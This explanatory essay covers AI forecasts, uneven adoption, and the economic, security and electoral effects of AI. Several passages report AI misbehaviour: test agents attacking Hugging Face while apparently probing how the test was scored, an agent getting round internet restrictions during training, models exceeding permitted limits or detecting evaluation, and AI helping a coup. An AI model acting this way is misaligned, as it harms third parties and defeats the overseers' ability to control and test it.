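The AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace its scenario had predicted, and later raised the estimate to about 75%.

The scenario allowed 26 months, from April 2025 to June 2027, to reach a fully self-improving AI. At 65% of that pace, it would take 40 months, until August 2028, and at 75%, about 35 months, until early 2028. These figures assume that the shortfall stays the same, but in the scenario AI speeds up its own development, so an early delay could delay later stages further. The scenario was also faster than its authors expected, since the three who later joined the *Common Ground* essay had median dates of 2028 and 2031 when they published the scenario.

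The largest shortfall may be partly due to a mistaken starting estimate. *AI 2027* estimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said this estimate was too high and predated the publication of METR's experiment with programmers. By late 2025 the speed-up had reached roughly the level the group had assumed for the start of the year. As the group says, the grade is arguably harsh for that reason, but being wrong about the present is a real problem for a forecast, especially when the whole forecast depends on that number growing.

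AI companies' revenue, however, is ahead of what *AI 2027* predicted, and its lead has grown since the first grading, according to the forecasters' reply on the blog Second Thoughts. Forecasters of earlier technologies often predicted the technology roughly correctly but expected people to adopt it too soon. *AI 2027* has so far overestimated technical progress and underestimated demand, at least from paying customers. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a company can pay for AI long before it changes how it works, and the executives' reports of no effect on productivity would support that argument.

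The forecasters moved their dates later in 2025, then slightly earlier in August 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor have not given a date, which spares them the embarrassment of revising one but also makes it harder to credit them if they turn out to be right.

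## What uneven adoption means for forecasts of political and social change from AI

AI's possible effects need very different amounts of adoption, so a single date for the arrival of transformative AI wouldn't be enough to predict when each effect will occur. A country's productivity can't rise much until thousands of firms use a technology well. But one criminal gang can use it to attack a hospital, and governments and investors can react to a capability before anybody has it.

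| Kind of effect | Examples | Does slow adoption delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wide-use effects | Faster growth, mass unemployment, better public services | Yes |
| Few-user effects | Cyberattacks, surveillance, military advantage, seizure of power | Much less |
| Belief effects | Investment, regulation, rivalry between states | No |

Someone who expects AI to spread slowly can reasonably doubt that it will cause mass unemployment by 2030, but slow adoption is no reason to doubt that it will cause serious cyberattacks. It would also be a mistake to conclude from a cyberattack that most office jobs are about to disappear.

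### Effects that need wide use

Economists who forecast growth from AI have to assume something about adoption. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, do so openly. They are economists at the OECD, and they multiply three numbers:

productivity gain = improvement per task × share of tasks AI can speed up × share of firms using AI intensively

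The estimate assumes a 30% improvement, the average of the three most precise experimental results. AI can speed up 50 to 80% of tasks in fields such as finance and software, but about 10 to 30% in farming, mining and construction. A firm counts as a user only if it regularly uses AI in its core business, a stricter test than the US Census Bureau's.

Three scenarios for AI adoption follow S-curves based on how electricity, computers and the internet, and mobile phones spread. In these scenarios, between 30% and about 60% of firms in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany would be intensive users of AI by 2034, compared with 15% to 50% in France, Italy and Japan.

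Suppose AI can raise productivity by 30% on 40% of the tasks in an economy. If 30% of firms use it intensively, overall productivity rises by 3.6% (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3). If 60% of firms do, it rises by 7.2% with the same AI.

| Scenario | AI's contribution to yearly growth in labour productivity, G7 countries |
|---|---|
| Slow adoption, AI of 2023 | 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points |
| Medium adoption, AI of 2023 with extra software | 0.5 to 1.0 points |
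| Fast adoption, AI of 2023 with extra software | 0.8 to 1.3 points |

The slow scenario also assumes weaker AI, so only the last two rows isolate the effect of adoption, which is about 0.3 points a year. Even the highest figure is similar to what information technology added in the United States during the 1990s boom. But the researchers based their judgments of which tasks AI can speed up on the language models of 2023. Today's models can do much more, so the forecasts may be too low even if they are right about adoption.

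Other forecasts vary more. According to Filippucci and colleagues, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 points a year over a decade. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) contrasts his forecast with one from Goldman Sachs, which estimated that widespread adoption "could eventually" raise world output by 7% over ten years, or about 0.7% a year. The Goldman estimate assumes widespread adoption, so it isn't tied to a particular decade.

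*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 but the American economy to grow by only 2.5% a year. Standard forecasts are 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

The researchers also asked what would happen if AI progress were "rapid", with AI surpassing people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the researchers' own summary. In that scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, making the economy 25% larger that year than in the main forecast. AI experts expected 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*,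 which notes that growth averaged about 4% in the postwar boom. Experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, so better forecasts of capability would not have reduced their disagreement much.

Slow adoption doesn't always make these changes gentler. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models an economy in which AI improves quickly, institutions adapt slowly and governments redistribute too little income. The model produces a deep financial and economic contraction. The paper, which calls itself a stress test rather than a forecast, shows that the danger can come from firms automating jobs faster than governments can change taxes and benefits.

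### Effects that need only a few users

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI does harm only when somebody uses it. This is also true of a cyberattack, but the attacker may be the only user. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend basing safety and security measures on what AI can do, while labour and education policy can wait for evidence from the economy.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 needed even less adoption than that. The OpenAI agents that carried it out were taking part in a test, so no customer had bought them and no criminal had chosen the target. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. One incident can't show how often this will happen, but it does show that a capability can cause harm outside a laboratory before it reaches ordinary users.

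The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also describes growing evidence that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in real cyberattacks. Much of this evidence comes from AI companies' analyses of their own products. These companies can't see attackers who run freely available models on their own computers, so they probably miss many cases.

Slow adoption of AI can make cyberattacks worse, because defense depends on many organizations using it, while an attack doesn't. Suppose a new AI tool finds flaws in hospital software, and 6,000 of a country's 10,000 hospitals use it to repair theirs within a year. The other 4,000 remain exposed, and a single gang with the same tool can find the flaws and look for every hospital that still has them.

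A government could also use AI for surveillance without anyone else having to adopt it. Its citizens already carry the phones that produce the data, and language models could now do much of the reading that Chinese websites hired censors to do in 2011. The government would still need police to act on what the software found.

Using AI to gain a military advantage or seize power requires more adoption than a cyberattack does. An army has to buy AI systems, connect them to its weapons and train its soldiers to use them, which can take many years. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could help a small group take over a country, because it could do the work of soldiers and officials who might refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because Soviet commanders would not attack the Russian parliament.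 But AI can't replace disobedient soldiers until the army relies on it heavily, so this risk depends on adoption inside a few organisations and could arise even if the rest of the economy hardly uses AI.

### Effects that need only belief

In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and they used this "missile gap" to argue for building more American ones. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful, but the belief had already affected policy and an election.

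Expectations about AI are affecting politics. Groups linked to the AI industry had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by mid-July 2026, hoping to influence future regulation, according to WYSU (2026), an American public radio station. Opponents have organised too, including people in Utah who demonstrated against a new data centre. Some of their concerns, such as energy bills, arise from construction that investors are paying for because they expect future demand.

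Governments have begun to negotiate over AI systems that nobody has built. On 25 September 2026, after Donald Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions". China's statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Four days later, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it in "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development".

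AI companies have also paused some of their own work in response to things their systems had already done. In August, OpenAI announced it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In September, it paused more work because an agent had got round restrictions on internet access during training. It also shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports".

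None of these decisions had to wait for offices to reorganise around AI. They also don't show that superintelligence is near, since people can act on sincere beliefs that are wrong, as politicians who feared a missile gap did. The effects of such beliefs can end as suddenly as they began. If investors lost confidence, they could cancel data centres within months, even while the number of people using AI kept rising.

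### Do great powers rise by inventing or by adopting?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country overtakes its rivals by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than they do, whoever invented it. As Wellisz (2024) explains in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, this contradicts the "leading sector" theory that countries rise by dominating a few important new industries. Governments that compete over AI tend to concentrate on who will build the best system first, which Ding thinks is a mistake.

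*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, discusses his main cases. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the most celebrated chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy as machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through its factories. In the 1980s, Japan dominated consumer electronics but did not overtake the United States, contrary to the leading-sector theory. Ding attributes this to computers spreading faster and further through the American economy.

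Ding thinks the difference came from training. A country needs many ordinary engineers who can apply a technology, as well as a few brilliant ones who can extend it. The ordinary engineers learned at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes during Britain's industrial revolution, and took computer science degrees in the computer age. China does well on measures of AI research such as papers and patents, but Ding judged that the United States was better placed to train the people who would put AI to use.

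Daniel Drezner, one of the reviewers, points out that nobody can be sure which technologies are general-purpose until they have spread, so the theory is better for explaining the past than for guiding policy. He also thinks it leaves out politics: adoption creates losers who may resist it, and leaders have little reason to make investments that take decades to produce benefits. Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, want Ding to say in advance which kinds of training work, so that he can't call a country's training good just because the technology spread there.

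David Kang suggests a simpler explanation for Japan's failure to overtake the United States: it had far fewer people. China has about four times the American population, so it could match America's total output with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size. In the early 1990s, Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's, with about 85% of America's output per person. China's economy is now about 65% of the size of America's and much less efficient. Ding's reply shows that Japan was a serious challenger, but it doesn't rule out population as a reason Japan fell short.

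In reply to Drezner, Ding cites a researcher who identifies general-purpose technologies early by counting how many kinds of patent mention them. He also thinks leaders can use his theory to see what to avoid. In his view, American officials worry too much about inventions leaking to China and would harm their own country by turning away Chinese students who could add to its supply of AI engineers.

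Ding studies only three industrial revolutions, although he also tests his theory on the spread of computing across a larger group of countries. His evidence concerns the effects of widespread use over decades. It doesn't show whether a country could gain a decisive advantage from a capability that needs only a few users, such as breaking into a rival's military networks, while both economies were still learning to use AI. Fear of such an advantage gives officials a reason to guard inventions, and Ding's history doesn't address that reason.

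### Governments that adopt more slowly than companies

Adoption can also be uneven within a country. Before a government agency can use a model that an AI company's staff already have, it must find the money, check security and follow purchasing rules. If companies release a new model every four months and an agency takes 18 months to approve one, the agency will always be at least four versions behind.

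*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* uses air traffic control as an example of how long governments can postpone an obvious improvement. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising have become clear. Narayanan and Kapoor think individual habits change slowly but predictably, while reforms that require many organisations to agree are much less certain.

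Even experts who study AI full-time struggle to keep up with it. Sarma and colleagues note that four leading companies released major models within 25 days in late 2025, and that the first *International AI Safety Report* needed two updates within a year. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often detect when someone is testing them, so testers may miss dangerous capabilities. They also describe a dilemma for governments, which may make useless rules if they act early and leave people unprotected if they wait for proof.

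To oversee AI companies, a government needs a fairly small number of people who can test the newest models and the legal power to obtain those models. It doesn't need to use AI in every tax office. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already do some of this testing. Oversight could therefore improve much faster than public services, if companies give the testers access. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, but both promises are voluntary.

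AI has to be widely used to change public services, but rushing its adoption can do harm. The Dutch tax authority used software to help identify parents who might be cheating on childcare benefits. Officials wrongly accused thousands of families, many of them with immigrant backgrounds, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The software was only part of the problem, but adopting it faster would have hurt more families.

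Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments decide in advance which events should make them change their plans, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project by itself, or AI doing more than half of AI research. Governments would then not have to agree on a date for AGI. In exercises held in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The weakness is that governments would depend on AI companies to report how much AI research is done by AI.

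### The AI elections of 2024 and 2026

The 2024 American presidential election was supposed to be the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). Experts warned that AI could flood voters with deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings) and false evidence of fraud. In January 2024, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most serious global risk over the next two years. That month, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

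Later studies found much less manipulation than the experts had feared. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of political AI content from elections around the world in 2024. Half involved no attempt to deceive. In one, a candidate who had lost his voice used an artificial one. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made the deceptive content cheaply without AI. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute counted 27 AI fakes that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and found no evidence that any had changed a result.

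These studies count only the content that somebody noticed, and Meta has an interest in a low figure. Half a percentage point could also decide a close election, and none of the studies could detect an effect that small. But many people predicted manipulation of those elections on a scale that the researchers should have noticed, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that manipulation on that scale did not appear.

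The forecasters seem to have assumed that a few people using AI could manipulate an election. One person can make a fake video, but changing an election usually means reaching and persuading many thousands of voters. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made this argument in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), writing that most people see little misinformation and the few who seek it out already have plenty, so making it easier to produce should change little.

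American campaigns used AI far more in the November 2026 midterm elections than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 164 advertisements made or altered with AI by early September, on which campaigns had spent just under $80 million. CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* (2026) reported at least 220 by mid-October, with spending of over $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. Most of the money goes on showing an advertisement, not on making it, so these totals are a better measure of exposure than of how much work was done with AI. The October total is a little over 1% of the $10.8 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact had forecast for all political advertising in the cycle.

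Foreign governments are experimenting with AI too. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that OpenAI said in October it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to write almost 100 false news stories under the names of seven invented reporters. Some legitimate news outlets published their work, so the operatives could deceive editors, but nobody has shown that they changed any votes. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports a different worry, that voters will start to doubt real recordings, which can't be measured by counting fakes.

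Evidence that AI can persuade people has become stronger since 2024. In "AI systems out-persuade expert humans" (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money, which is a much harder test than asking people whether an argument sounds convincing.

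An experiment in which AI changes people's political opinions doesn't show that AI can decide elections. Participants agree to talk with the AI, while most voters ignore political messages. Participants' opinions may also drift back before polling day, and rival campaigns can use the same AI against each other. A better test would offer AI conversations to a random group of voters weeks before an election, then compare their votes with those of similar people who received no offer.

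The results from 2024 don't settle the question either, because voters now consult AI themselves. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation in which one in five voters planned to use AI to research a contest on their ballot. Twice as many had already received election information from an AI search summary, but only 1% considered AI their most credible source. The article also reports that groups on the left and right now study chatbots' answers about candidates. If people keep asking chatbots for political advice, the companies that make them could influence far more voters than a fake video could.

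That influence could also be good for voters. Ahmed helped the Brennan Center, an American legal institute, test popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently rejected false claims about elections, such as stories of rigged voting machines, but most could not recognise AI-generated pictures or recordings, even ones they had made.

### A forecast in two parts

A forecaster can avoid many of these confusions by estimating separately when a capability will arrive and how long its effect will take. Suppose she wants to know whether AI will add at least one percentage point a year to productivity growth by 2035. She thinks the necessary capability will arrive in 2028, 2032 or 2040, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. She expects the effect to follow 3, 10 or 20 years later, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Each cell in the table below gives the year the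 effect would occur and the probability of that combination.

| Capability arrives | Lag of 3 years (0.2) | Lag of 10 years (0.5) | Lag of 20 years (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 (0.3) | 2031: 0.06 | 2038: 0.15 | 2048: 0.09 |
| 2032 (0.3) | 2035: 0.06 | 2042: 0.15 | 2052: 0.09 |
| 2040 (0.4) | 2043: 0.08 | 2050: 0.20 | 2060: 0.12 |

The capability has a 0.6 chance of arriving by 2035, but its effect on growth has only a 0.12 chance of appearing by then, because only two of the nine combinations of arrival date and lag produce it in time. If the forecaster raises the chance of a three-year lag from 0.2 to 0.6, the chance of the effect triples to 0.36, although her view of the technology hasn't changed. An effect that needs only a few users, such as a cyberattack, and follows within a year of the same capability has a 0.6 chance by 2035. Two people who agree about AI research could therefore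 disagree about whether to expect an economic boom and still agree that they should prepare for cyberattacks.

The result is also sensitive to the deadline. Moving the deadline from 2035 to 2034 halves the chance of the effect on growth, to 0.06, because one of the two combinations falls in 2035. A real forecast should spread the probabilities over more years.

Evidence about when AI will reach a given capability comes from surveys, prediction sites and trends in test scores. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting site, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus's definition of AGI is easier to meet than the ones many researchers use. The large survey of AI researchers has a median of 2047, which would imply a chance well below 0.6 by 2035. Forecasters have also tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when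 they were asked, though the evidence for this pattern is limited.

American factories waited a long time for productivity gains after they got electric motors, which favours the longer estimates of the lag. Experience with chatbots also counts against a three-year lag, since most executives surveyed by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues had seen no effect on productivity about three years after ChatGPT's release. But those executives were describing much weaker AI than the forecast concerns. Strong AGI might need less reorganisation, as Patel argues, and Sarma and colleagues suggest that it could help deploy itself. The lag would then depend on the capability, and it would be a mistake to multiply the two probabilities as if they were independent.

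The forecaster should raise her estimate of the chance of a three-year lag if large, regulated firms begin adopting new models almost as quickly as start-ups do and their output per worker then rises within a year or two. She should lower it if models keep improving while those firms' projects remain small trials.
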